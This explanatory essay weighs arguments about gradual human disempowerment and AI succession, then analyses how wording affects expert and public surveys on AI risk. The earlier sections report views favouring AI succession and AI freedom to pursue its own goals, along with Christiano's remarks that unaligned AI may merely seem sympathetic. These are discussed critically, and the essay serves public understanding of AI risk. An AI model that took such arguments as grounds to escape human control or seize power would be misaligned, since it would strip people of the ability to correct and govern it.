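*When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) argues that losing autonomy, the ability to decide the course of one's own life, would itself be an existential loss. A person who lives under someone else's arbitrary power isn't free, even if the master is kind. By this standard, an AI-run world where everyone was healthy and cheerful would still have lost something essential. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* concludes that safety research should directly protect people's control over the world, as well as making AI do what people intend.

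*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* replies that humans are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that an aligned AI could be better in every respect. Refusing to let it make decisions could be a grave mistake, and letting it do so might even give people more effective control over their circumstances. For example, a patient who lets a surgeon operate may have more control over the rest of their life.

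The surgeon comparison works only while the patient can refuse or change surgeons. A defender of autonomy could accept any amount of delegation as long as people can reverse it. On that view, some worlds where AI makes most decisions would move to the "humans in charge" row of the four-case table.

Personal autonomy is also different from humanity's control over its future. The computer scientist Richard Sutton points out that most people have no influence over who controls nuclear weapons and little over the state they live in. They still choose their work, friends and beliefs. People could keep those choices under an AI government or lose them under a human one. So personal autonomy is a clearer reason to protect people from interference, whoever governs, than to keep humans in government.

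Someone who values collective control for its own sake has to decide how much it matters compared with other goods. Suppose a democracy run by humans leaves a tenth of its people in poverty, while an AI-run world has no poverty but its people can never vote the AI out. A person who prefers the democracy values control highly enough to accept other people's poverty to keep it. A person who prefers the AI-run world may still regret the loss of control. We would learn less from comparing the AI-run world with a human tyranny, since the tyrant's subjects have no control either.

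### Control as protection

On a different view, humans need power mainly because they can't rely on anyone else to look after them. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, the researcher David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, describes the worry that humans could become a "useless head of state" for a huge machine economy that they neither run nor understand. Keeping them alive might cost very little, and they might keep their property rights, but Duvenaud thinks neither is certain.

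A commenter on an online summary of Kulveit and colleagues' paper considers this too pessimistic. Retired people live on savings, pensions and investments without working. Most people don't live in fear, even though the rest of society combined is far stronger than any individual, because the law protects them. The commenter adds that the aristocrats who lost influence during the Industrial Revolution didn't necessarily become worse off as individuals, while most other people gained. Humans and AI systems with different goals might similarly both gain from trade.

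Another reader asked whether chimpanzees or dolphins could have set up a legal system that kept humans out of their habitats, and whether AI systems that invested better than humans would end up owning everything. The comparison with retirees is also weak because workers have reasons to protect pensions that AI systems might lack: they have parents and expect to grow old themselves. But AI systems might have been trained to respect the law, and nobody could have trained human settlers to do so before they reached the chimpanzees' habitats.

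Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, takes a position between these. He thinks a future that humans don't control could still be good for them, but that this would be very hard to arrange, wouldn't happen by default, and is least likely if people lose control without meaning to.

If control matters only as protection against value loss, disempowerment is bad to the extent that it makes value loss more likely. The commenter and Duvenaud then disagree about how likely the future is to go badly if AI is in charge. In the invented table, that probability is 71%, compared with 23% if humans are in charge. Someone who put the risk under AI at 20% would have little reason to resist disempowerment. No past case is similar enough to show which estimate is right.

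### Whether AI successors could carry value

Both of these arguments are about what happens to humans, and the commenter on Kulveit and colleagues' paper also objects to that focus. The commenter argues that AI systems may have interests that deserve consideration, and that distinguishing minds by whether they can feel is easier to defend than distinguishing them by whether they are biological or silicon, which seems arbitrary. People think it good that children grow up and peacefully pursue their own goals. The commenter thinks AI systems with their own goals should have the same freedom, and that a flourishing AI civilisation might be worth working for even if humans had relatively little power in it.

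Some people go further and hope that AI will replace humanity. *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, a 2026 Vox newsletter, describes a talk by Daniel Faggella, a leading advocate of this idea. He argued that consciousness may be the most precious thing in the universe, and that humanity may not be the best way to carry it forward. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) distinguishes Faggella, who opposes tormenting or destroying humans, from more extreme believers, and mentions a 2015 attempt to found a religion that would worship an AI as a god. It warns that such an ideology could persuade people to give up setting humanity's goals, and so to lose control without resisting.

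Sutton has made one of the best-known cases for accepting succession. In Dwarkesh Patel's 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, he gave it in four steps:

1. No government or organisation can impose a single view of how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence.
4. The most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time.

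Sutton concluded that AI or technologically enhanced humans will inevitably succeed people as they are now. In *The future of AI* (Sutton, 2026), a talk summary, he calls AI the next big step in the universe's development and says people should embrace it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

Even if all four steps are right, they show only that succession will happen. Sutton agreed with Patel that the result could be good or bad. He gave separate reasons for optimism: people have tried to understand intelligence for thousands of years, humanity's record is poor, and people can choose to regard AI systems as their offspring and be proud of them.

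Patel replied that kinship isn't enough. The Nazis were human, yet people would be alarmed to learn that the next generation would be Nazis. Dissatisfaction with the present isn't enough either, since a Russian who wanted to be rid of the tsar still had reason to ask what the Bolsheviks were planning. Patel suggested giving AI systems good values, as parents try to do for their children, without dictating what they do with their lives. Sutton asked whether there are any universal values that everyone can agree on, and said that any change should be voluntary. That condition is hard to reconcile with inevitability, because people can't meaningfully consent to something that will happen regardless.

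According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton has also argued that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical. Christiano answers this kind of argument in a post on the moral value of unaligned AI. He argues that an AI might be able to suffer, and so deserve kind treatment, but have goals that would make a terrible future, so people can owe it compassion without having to hand it control of the universe. Christiano also fears that companies will build systems that are very good at seeming sympathetic. He thinks people who expect AI to resemble their children should also consider that it might resemble an automated PepsiCo, which spreads through space and maximises something like profit.

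But Christiano doesn't think every unaligned AI would waste the future. He calls an AI a "good successor" if giving it control would be better than a gamble with a 90% chance of an aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. If extinction is worth 0 and an aligned AI is worth 1, a good successor must produce a future worth more than 0.9. One candidate would be a civilisation that evolved inside a computer simulation under conditions much like Earth's. Its members would have roughly as good a claim to the universe as humans do, and Christiano finds it plausible that humans should follow the golden rule and treat them as humans would want aliens to treat humanity.

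He guessed that unaligned AI pursuing its own goals would recover about 25% of the expected value lost by failing to build aligned AI, though more thought might change the figure to 0% or to more than 90%. That range is too wide for the 25% figure to be reliable for planning, but the guess conflicts with the usual assumption that an AI takeover would produce nothing of value. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* suggests that this assumption often comes from the stereotype of a machine that turns everything into paperclips. Systems that learn from human writing might pick up some human values, though they could also learn to describe those values without sharing them.

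*Eigenism* (2026) criticises some arguments for succession for counting only total welfare. If digital minds are cheaper to run and easier to please than humans, these arguments seem to favour replacing humans with them, which would be an AI version of Parfit's repugnant conclusion. *Eigenism* proposes giving individuals more moral weight when they contribute something irreplaceable to a community, so that billions of interchangeable AI agents would add little value. This avoids the conclusion that humans should be replaced, but it seems to imply that a lonely person whom nobody would miss counts for less than a popular one, which many people would find harder to accept than the original problem.

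*The Memetics of AI Successionism* argues that succession appeals to people because thinking about the dangers of AI is painful, and deciding that humanity's replacement would be heroic or inevitable can ease the discomfort. That may explain why the idea spreads, but a comforting belief can still be true, and the opposite belief, that humans are uniquely valuable, is comforting too.

Christiano would still prefer an aligned AI to an unaligned one that was probably a good successor, because people who keep control can think for longer before deciding whether to hand it over, and handing it over probably can't be undone. His argument is weaker if the humans in charge might make a bad choice permanent before they finish thinking. *Eigenism* warns that some utilitarians might release rogue AI systems to prevent humans from making such a choice. In the four-case table, humans who keep control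 end up in a lasting tyranny 23% of the time, and then only the tyrants could decide whether to hand over power.

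## How does the wording change what experts answer?

Survey teams have asked AI researchers about AI's effect on humanity in many ways, and the results can seem to contradict one another. Some questions describe different events, so their answers should differ. When questions describe the same event in different words, a gap between the answers is a framing effect. It isn't always easy to distinguish these two cases.

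### The AI Impacts surveys

Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led the best-known series of expert surveys, run in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Grace and colleagues report the 2022 and 2023 surveys together. In 2022 they invited people who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences, and 738 took part. In 2023 they added four more venues, invited about 20,000 researchers and heard from 2,778. The response rate was 15%, compared with 17% in 2022.

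To keep the survey short, the team showed each respondent a random selection of the questions. On some topics, it also ran a split-ballot experiment, randomly assigning respondents to different wordings of a question. Because the assignment is random, the groups should hold similar views, so a large gap between their answers probably comes from the wording.

All respondents got the five-outcome question about high-level machine intelligence. In 2023, 2,704 people answered it.

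| Long-run impact on humanity | Mean answer | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 23% | 10% |
| Good on balance | 29% | 25% |
| Roughly neutral | 21% | 20% |
| Bad on balance | 18% | 15% |
| Extremely bad | 9% | 5% |

The medians add up to only 75% because each is the middle answer for its row, and the five may come from different respondents.

A journalist could write either a hopeful or an alarming headline from these answers. Most respondents (68%) thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 58% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, and 38% gave them at least 10%. The journalist could also report the average probability of an extremely bad outcome as 5%, using the median, or 9%, using the mean, which is higher because a minority gave very high answers. Many of the same people are counted in both the hopeful and the alarming figures. Even among those who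 thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave extremely good ones at least a 5% chance.

### Three wordings for extinction

Later in the survey, respondents got one of three questions about extinction. All three began "What probability do you put on" and asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They differed only in the cause they named and in whether they set a time limit.

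| Cause named in the question | Time limit | Answers (2022; 2023) | Median in 2022 | Median in 2023 | Gave at least 10% in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances" | None | 149; 1,321 | 5% | 5% | 47% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | None | 162; 661 | 10% | 10% | 51% |
| "future AI advances" | 100 years | Not asked; 655 | – | 5% | 41% |

In both years, the median estimate for extinction caused by losing control of advanced AI was twice the median for extinction caused by AI advances in general. This is odd, because the first is a case of the second and so can't be more likely. Perhaps naming a route to disaster makes the disaster easier to imagine. Some respondents may also have taken the "inability to control" as given and estimated how bad things would get if it happened.

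The medians make this effect look bigger than it is, though. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few answers change. In 2023, 47% of those who got the general wording answered 10% or more, and the median was 5%. Among those who got the wording about control, 51% did, and the median was 10%. With groups of this size, a gap of four percentage points would occur by chance roughly one time in ten even if the wording made no difference. The 2022 survey showed the same pattern, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but it had only about 150 answers to each question.

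The 100-year limit lowered the share who gave catastrophe at least a 10% chance from 47% to 41%. That gap is unlikely to be due to chance, and respondents had a good reason to answer differently, because the limit rules out catastrophes in later centuries. It may be surprising that the limit mattered so little. Either most of these researchers think that any catastrophe would come within a century, or many of them paid no attention to the period.

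In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Grace reasons that if the typical respondent puts the risk at 5% within 100 years, then the risk over all time must be at least 5%. This reasoning is sound for one consistent person. But applied to the question about control, it implies an overall risk of at least 10%, while the people who estimated the overall risk directly gave a median of 5%. It seems safer to read the three medians as one rough answer of between 5% and 10%.

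All three medians cover disempowerment as well as extinction. Grace says the team wanted to include futures that are "effectively the end of humanity" even if some people survive. She concedes that nobody can tell how much of the probability is for literal extinction. It may be a small part, she says, because some respondents mentioned other disasters in their comments. She adds that "extinction" and "disempowerment" may bring different causes to mind. A headline about a "5% chance of extinction" therefore overstates what respondents said.

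### Larger effects, and smaller ones

Wording made much more difference when the survey asked about dates. It asked some respondents how many years it would take before high-level machine intelligence had a given chance, such as 50%, of being feasible. It asked others how likely this was by fixed dates, such as 10, 20 and 50 years from now. The 50% point was 17 years away in the first group's answers and 34 years away in the second group's.

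An even larger gap appeared between two questions that seem to describe the same achievement. The combined forecast reached 50% in 2047 for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, but not until 2116 for machines that could do every occupation. An occupation consists of tasks, so the dates should be close, and Grace and colleagues don't know why they aren't. One possible explanation they mention is that people asked about occupations had to start by giving dates for four particular jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, and then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated.

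This gap also matters when experts are asked whether AI will be good or bad. To judge the long-run impact of advanced AI, they have to imagine its arrival, and a machine built in 2047 would arrive in a different world from one built in 2116.

Other wording changes made no difference. In 2023, half of those who answered a question about AI safety research saw a definition with an extra example, about bias in AI systems. They were no more or less likely than the other half to want society to give such research a higher priority. About 70% of all respondents wanted this.

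Answers can also differ when the wording is the same. A different team put the same five outcomes to 524 researchers in 2019 and got a median of 2% for "extremely bad", while AI Impacts got 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. That difference is nearly as large as the one between the extinction wordings, so a difference of a few percentage points between surveys is weak evidence of either a wording effect or a change in opinion.

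### Objections to the questions

After newspapers reported the 2023 results, several researchers complained that the survey was biased towards alarm. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collects their objections.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He objected that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some required respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist. He is right that many researchers doubt this. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) found that only 51% of AI researchers agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable, while 24% disagreed. But the assumption can't account for the 5% median. The five-outcome question includes it,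 while the general question about extinction mentions only "future AI advances", and both got the same median.

Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and regretted it. He objected that it invited "baseless speculation" about extinction without specifying how or when it would happen or what the AI could do. More detail would make the answers easier to interpret, but not necessarily lower, because the only wording that included a mechanism, even a vague one, had the highest median answer.

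Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, noted that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI and ethics. She also suspected that senior people with full inboxes were less likely to reply. Grace and colleagues found that seniority had little effect on the probability people gave to extremely bad outcomes. They have no similar check for researchers who publish only at the ethics conferences, who might well see the risks differently.

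Others pointed out that AI Impacts has received funds from organisations connected with effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as one of the main threats to humanity's survival. Grace told Scientific American that she couldn't do much about criticism of who the team were, but that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting AI to drive humans extinct. In the FAQ she adds that funding for this kind of survey is easy to find, so the team has little reason to please anyone. The team also paid respondents around $100,000 in total to attract people with no special interest in the subject.

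Her evidence on who responded is stronger than either of these replies. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". About 95% of the people who answered any questions in 2023 finished the survey, so hardly anyone quit when they reached the questions about extinction. Among respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, the median probability of extinction or severe disempowerment was still 5%. These respondents are unlikely to have joined the survey to campaign about a subject they had barely considered.

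That last result can also count against the survey. If people who remember only a few conversations about the subject give the same number as everyone else, expertise may have little effect on the number. Dietterich doubts that most respondents carried out a careful risk analysis, and wants funders to pay for research on each risk and benefit. Grace and colleagues agree that their respondents are experts in AI and not in forecasting. Grace makes the more modest argument that the survey disproves a claim people had often made, that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk. A median of 2%, 5% or 10% would disprove that claim about equally well.

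### A main worry is not a probability

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London think that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future and hides how varied their views are. In June and July 2024 they sent a survey to 99,516 people who had posted AI papers online, and analysed 4,260 responses. The survey included the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted 3,718 written answers, assigning each to up to three categories.

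| Category | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

The UCL team presents the 3% as a corrective to the attention that politicians and the media give to existential risk. The figure doesn't conflict with AI Impacts' results, because a person's main worry depends on much more than how probable something is.

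Imagine 100 researchers who all give human extinction a 5% chance and are certain that AI will spread misinformation. If someone asks each of them for one worry, all 100 might name misinformation. Existential risk would then score 0% in the UCL survey and have a median of 5% in AI Impacts' survey, even though everyone had answered both truthfully. People may also name the problem they meet at work, the one they think somebody could fix, or the one that other people neglect. And someone who gives extinction only a 1% chance might still name it, because nothing else would be as bad.

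The UCL team doesn't claim to have measured probabilities. In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, members of the team write that the value of the answers "lay not in their predictive power" but in showing how people close to the technology see its risks now.

The 3% also depends on how the team sorted the answers. The team put "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction" under existential risk and an answer about the "eventual disempowerment of humans" under disempowerment. An answer about high-stakes decisions by AI that may not share our interests went under alignment and control. AI Impacts' wording would combine at least the first two categories. All three add up to 8.4%, or somewhat less if some answers fell into more than one category. That is still a small minority, but close to the share for misinformation.

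AI Impacts also asked about concern, which allows a better comparison with UCL's survey. In 2023 it asked 1,345 researchers how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. False information, such as deepfakes, ranked highest, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. Manipulation of public opinion followed at 79%, then dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, and authoritarian rulers using it to control their populations, both at 73%. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with the wrong goals ranked only seventh for extreme concern. The answers were closer to UCL's when the question was too, which suggests that the surveys differ mostly because of what they asked, and much less because of whom they asked.

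Grace and colleagues point out that "concern" is ambiguous, since respondents might rate a scenario highly because it is likely, because it would be disastrous, or both. Rankings by concern and by severity can differ widely even within one group. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study of 272 experts who considered 24 kinds of risk. The risk of overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it ranked eighth when experts chose the three that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030, but twentieth by severity. This may be partly because experts rated severity only for risks in their own field but chose their main concerns from the whole list. The most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared in the top three of only 26.8% of experts.

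The two teams also disagree about whose sample is better. Grace says the UCL survey, which offered no payment, had a response rate of 4%, against 15% for hers, while O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%. The 7.6% includes all 7,595 people who started the UCL survey, while the 4% includes only the 4,260 whose answers the team analysed. People with strong views may be overrepresented in either survey, and O'Donovan and colleagues acknowledge that theirs probably attracted people who like answering such questions.

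### Benefits against risks

The UCL survey also asked for an overall verdict, but not the same one as AI Impacts. According to Tech Brew (2025), 54% of the researchers said AI has more benefits than risks, 33% said the two are roughly equal, and 9% said the risks are greater. In a 2023 survey of 216 computer science professors, which Grace and colleagues summarise, 72% were extremely or somewhat optimistic about where "we will land with AI in the end", and 17% were pessimistic.

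The UCL researchers look less hopeful than the professors or the 68% in AI Impacts' survey partly because a third of them chose the middle option. AI Impacts offered no middle option for the overall verdict. It calculated the 68% by comparing the probabilities each person gave to good and bad outcomes, counting exact ties for neither side. Among the UCL respondents who took a side, 86% chose benefits. The UCL question also didn't mention the long run or high-level machine intelligence, so some people may have considered chatbots and medical scans while others thought about machines that could replace them.

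"Roughly equal" could mean that a person expects little from AI either way, or that they expect both great benefits and great dangers. Another survey, by Bao and colleagues, separated these views by measuring risks and benefits independently. O'Donovan and colleagues report that 40.9% of the 2,352 AI scientists in that survey saw both high risks and high benefits, while 20.6% were simply positive and only 0.2% were indifferent. If the UCL respondents were similar, most of those in the middle expected both large benefits and large dangers, which a single scale from good to bad can't show.

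A question can also ask whether a disaster is plausible instead of asking for its probability. In 2022 a survey of people who publish on computational linguistics asked whether AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Of the 327 who took part, 36% agreed. IFLScience reports that some of the others objected to the comparison with nuclear war and would have agreed with something milder, so the survey team thought that 36% understated how many were seriously concerned. That may be right, but "plausible" is vague enough that the figure could also overstate concern. One researcher might call a 2% chance plausible, while another might use the word only for chances above 20%. In the same survey, 73% agreed that automation could plausibly change society this century as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Asking both questions lets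 people say they expect enormous change without calling it good or bad.

### Percentages and "1 in X"

The largest effect of wording in this field comes from the format of the answer. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asked two groups from the public to estimate existential risk from AI. The participants were college graduates, according to Grace and colleagues, not AI researchers or trained forecasters. One group answered in the usual way. The other first read examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, then answered in the form "1 in X". The second group's estimates were lower by nearly six orders of magnitude, or a factor of almost a million.

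If AI researchers responded in the same way, AI Impacts' 5% would fall by a factor of a million, to one in 20 million, which is more than 60 times less likely than the lightning strike. A government that believed the 5% figure would treat AI as an emergency, but it could reasonably ignore the risk of extinction if it believed the lower one.

The experiment changed the format and the examples together, so it doesn't show which affected the answers. Both could matter. On a scale from 0 to 100, 5 looks small, and someone who means only "very unlikely" might pick it without thinking of one in twenty. The lightning example gives people a tiny probability to compare against, so they may rate an event that seems far-fetched as about that likely or less.

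Grace gives several reasons in AI Impacts' FAQ for doubting that the effect undermines her survey. Someone who believed the chance was 0.0001% and wanted to enter a whole number would choose 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many respondents gave 10% or 50%, and it would be strange if all of them meant a minuscule number. As far as she knows, only one study has found the effect. If thinking about other rare events led people to lower their estimates, those who had thought most about advanced AI should give the lowest numbers, but theirs are similar or somewhat higher.

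Her first reason assumes that people already have a number in mind and then round it, but many probably don't. They may only feel that the outcome is unlikely but worth taking seriously, and answer 5% or one in ten million depending on the format. Her last reason is also weaker than it looks, because people who find the danger credible are more likely to spend time thinking about it. Her point about the rest of the distribution is harder to answer. Since 47% of researchers say 10% or more, confusion about small numbers would have to be very widespread to account for the results.

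Some evidence comes from a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, in which people who regularly work with probabilities estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Grace and colleagues give the medians.

| Group | Median chance of extinction from AI by 2100 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) | 0.38% | 0.10% to 0.75% |
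| AI experts | 3% | 0.49% to 10% |
| Experts on nuclear and biological risks | 2% | 1% to 4.03% |
| General experts on existential risk | 4.75% | 1.9% to 14% |

The superforecasters' median of 0.38% is about an eighth of the AI experts' 3%. Practice with probabilities may well lead to lower numbers, or superforecasters may just be more sceptical about AI. But 0.38% is still one in 263, far higher than one in 20 million. The tournament asked about literal extinction by a deadline, yet the AI experts' median was not far below the 5% that AI Impacts' respondents gave for extinction or disempowerment within 100 years. The groups were small, with 88 superforecasters and 74 experts of all kinds, so the intervals are wide.

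None of this proves that 5% is closer to the truth than one in 20 million. Grace herself says that even if the effect turned out to be common, people would still have to find out which format gives more reliable answers. Researchers could do that for events that have happened many times by comparing the estimates with the record, but they can't do it for human extinction.

### Since 2023

Grace ran another round of the AI Impacts survey in 2024. In July 2025, AlexChalk (2025) asked an online forum for more recent figures in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, and Grace replied that the results should be out soon. The 2023 answers are still the standard point of comparison, though they are now three years old. The UCL answers are from summer 2024, and Tech Brew notes that even these came before reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before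 answering.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers AI Impacts' general question about extinction or disempowerment, and compared their answers with those of the 1,321 researchers who got that question in 2023. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher figures. Newer models' figures were closer together but no higher. When asked to choose the most likely cause from four categories, almost all the models chose loss of control over AI.

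The 10% is twice the researchers' median, but it isn't independent evidence about the risk. Language models learn from text people have written, probably including much discussion of this survey, so their agreement may reflect how often such numbers appear online more than any separate assessment of the danger.

Researchers' views may have shifted too. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI systems. In 2023, AI Impacts asked researchers what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Only 35% chose a slower rate, while 27% chose the current one and 39% a faster one.

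The rise from 35% to more than half may reflect a large change of opinion after three years of rapid progress, but the questions also differed. The 2023 question covered all AI progress, not just frontier systems, and respondents had to assume that any change in speed would affect every project equally. Someone who wants the leading companies to slow down but AI for medicine to speed up could appear on opposite sides in the two surveys without having changed their mind.

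## How does the wording change what the public answers?

Wording affects the public's answers about AI too, though most polls in the United States lean negative. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five recent surveys by Pew, Gallup, Quinnipiac, Annenberg and Ipsos for the website Our World in Data. In all five, negative answers outnumbered positive ones.

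Roser used only surveys that chose people at random, and left out online panels that anyone can join. How people are recruited can change the results even when the wording stays the same. In an extreme example he gives, 20% of Americans under 30 in a poll of volunteers agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the same question to a randomly recruited panel, 3% did.

The table shows three of Roser's five surveys, all from 2026. The last row is a second question from the Ipsos survey, reported in ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026).

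| Pollster and month | What people judged | Negative | Positive | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June | How "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel | 52% more concerned than excited | 9% more excited than concerned | 37% chose the middle answer |
| Quinnipiac, March | Whether AI will do more harm or more good | 55% | 34% | 11% |
| Ipsos, October | Whether AI is good or bad for society | 57% | 42% | 1% |
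| Ipsos, October | Whether AI is good or bad for them personally | 49% | 50% | 1% |

### Where the optimists go

In the first three rows, the negative share varies only from 52% to 57%, while the positive share varies from 9% to 42%. Depending on the row, a journalist could write that fewer than one in ten Americans are positive about AI or that more than four in ten are.

The middle answer probably explains much of this. Gallup offered one too, and also got only 9% on the positive side. If the people in Pew's survey had answered the Ipsos question about society and matched its totals, about 5 of the 37 percentage points in the middle would have moved to the negative side and nearly all the rest to the positive side. That would suggest that many people in the middle are mild optimists who choose a positive answer only when they have to take a side.

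But the questions also differ in what they ask people to judge. Pew asks about feelings, Quinnipiac asks for a forecast, and Ipsos asks for a verdict. A parent whose child is leaving for university may feel more concerned than excited and still think that going will be good for the child. Similarly, someone could give Pew a negative answer and Ipsos a positive one without contradiction. To find out how much of the gap comes from the middle answer alone, a pollster would have to randomly assign people to answer the same question with or without it.

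Pollsters can cancel out some effects of format. Pew Research Center (2025) reverses the order of the answers for some people, so that a habit of picking the first option doesn't favour either end of the scale. Pollsters can't cancel out the effect of a middle option in the same way. They have to choose between including it, to count the people who are torn or indifferent, and leaving it out, to see which way those people lean.

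A question's wording may change even when a pollster repeats it for years. In 2021, when Pew first asked about concern and excitement, concerned people outnumbered excited ones by about two to one. The ratio is now more than five to one. Roser notes that the 2021 version used the phrase "artificial intelligence computer programs" and began with a short definition, which gave recognising speech or pictures as examples. Those examples sound fairly harmless, so the old wording may have made people less worried. The wording probably doesn't explain the whole change, because AI itself has changed so much since 2021.

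### Good for me, bad for society

The Ipsos survey contains an exception to the claim in Roser's title. In that survey, 57% said AI was bad for society, but respondents were evenly split on whether it was good or bad for them personally. The same people answered both questions, so the difference can't come from the sample. At least 8% of Americans must think AI is good for them but not for society, and the figure could be higher if others think the reverse.

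Those answers may all be sincere. A person might save an hour a day with an AI assistant and still worry about what AI does to elections or to other people's jobs. People know their own lives first-hand but learn about society mostly from the news, which covers disasters more than everyday benefits.

Strong feelings were mostly negative on both questions. For society, 17% said AI was extremely bad and 2% extremely good. For themselves, the figures were 15% and 3%. Reporting only that 50% call AI good for them personally leaves out how mild most of that approval is.

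Questions about jobs show a similar gap. In August 2025, according to Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025), 71% of Americans were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently. Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) asked about respondents' own households, and 53% were worried while 37% were not. The polls were ten months apart, but growing alarm about AI would have narrowed the gap between them.

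### Agreeing that AI is bad for humanity

In early December 2026, Reuters and Ipsos also asked 4,136 American adults whether they agreed with the statement that AI is bad for humanity. According to 凤凰网's *民调显示46%美国人对黄仁勋持负面看法，逾半数认为AI有害* (2026), a Chinese news report on the poll, 52% agreed, 31% disagreed, and the rest were unsure or didn't answer. In August 2025, 47% agreed.

The headline of Common Dreams' *Negative Views of AI Surge* (2026) says Americans call AI "Bad for Humanity". The pollsters wrote those words, and respondents only had to accept or reject them. Some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads out, which survey researchers call acquiescence bias. They do this because agreeing is polite or takes less effort, or because they think first of reasons why the statement might be true.

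Suppose that out of 100 people, 40 think AI is bad for humanity, 35 think it is good, 15 are unsure, and 10 agree with any statement they hear. If a poll used the statement "AI is bad for humanity," 50 people would agree and 35 would disagree. If it used "AI is good for humanity" instead, 45 would agree and 40 would disagree. Headlines could report each result accurately and still contradict each other.

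By the same arithmetic, if Americans were really split evenly, 21% of them would have to agree with any statement to produce the December result of 52 to 31. That seems high, and questions that didn't ask for agreement also got mostly negative answers. Among people who took a side, 63% were negative in the Reuters/Ipsos poll, compared with 62% in Quinnipiac's and 58% in the Ipsos survey about society. Acquiescence may have added a few points, but it probably didn't create the negative majority. Americans don't agree with every statement about AI, either. BusinessWorld reports that in the August 2025 poll only 36% thought AI would improve education, while 40% disagreed.

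People can also agree with two statements that seem opposed, because the statements can both be true. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) reports that 69.5% of Americans agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes, and 51.7% that it would have valuable ones. These figures add up to 121.2%, so at least a fifth of people agreed with both. In the same survey, 65.9% agreed that using AI this way would let humanity push beyond its current limits, and 59.4% that it would cross boundaries that should not be crossed.

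People can reject a negative statement about AI without endorsing a positive one. In the December Reuters/Ipsos poll, 31% of Americans rejected the statement that AI is bad for humanity, but only 13% said AI was having a positive effect on society. So at least 18% rejected the negative statement without saying that AI's effect was positive. They may think that AI does about as much good as harm, or that it is too early to tell.

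The rise from 47% to 52% is too large to be chance in samples of this size, but agreement didn't rise in both parties. In 2025, 49% of both Democrats and Republicans agreed with the statement. By December 2026, 60% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans did. Because President Trump supports the AI industry, people's views of him may have influenced their answers. The poll also followed the November failures in email and air travel, which may have affected the results, since 58% of Americans thought AI had probably played a part in them.

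A slightly different statement would give a different trend. In May 2023, Daily Maverick (2023) reported another Reuters/Ipsos poll, in which 61% of Americans said AI poses risks to humanity and 22% disagreed. The difference between that 61% and the 47% from 2025 doesn't show that the public calmed down, because it is much easier to agree that AI poses risks than that it is bad. A person who expects AI to do far more good than harm can still agree that it poses risks.

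In the 2023 poll, 70% of people who had voted for Trump in 2020 agreed, compared with 60% of Biden's voters. The change in wording makes these levels hard to compare with later polls, but it is less likely to explain why the parties later swapped places.

### Does concern about extinction mean belief in it?

In September 2026, Quinnipiac asked Americans, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" In reply, 38% said they were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Roser adds these together and concludes that 73% of Americans believe there is a risk that AI could threaten humanity's survival.

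That is true if "a risk" means any chance above zero, since few people are concerned about things they consider impossible. But concern, as in the survey of AI researchers, can reflect how bad an outcome would be as well as how likely it is, so we can learn little from the 73% about how likely people think the outcome is. The words "could potentially" also prompt people to think about what is possible, and "somewhat concerned" is an easy answer for someone who has never thought about the question and doesn't want to seem indifferent to the end of the world.

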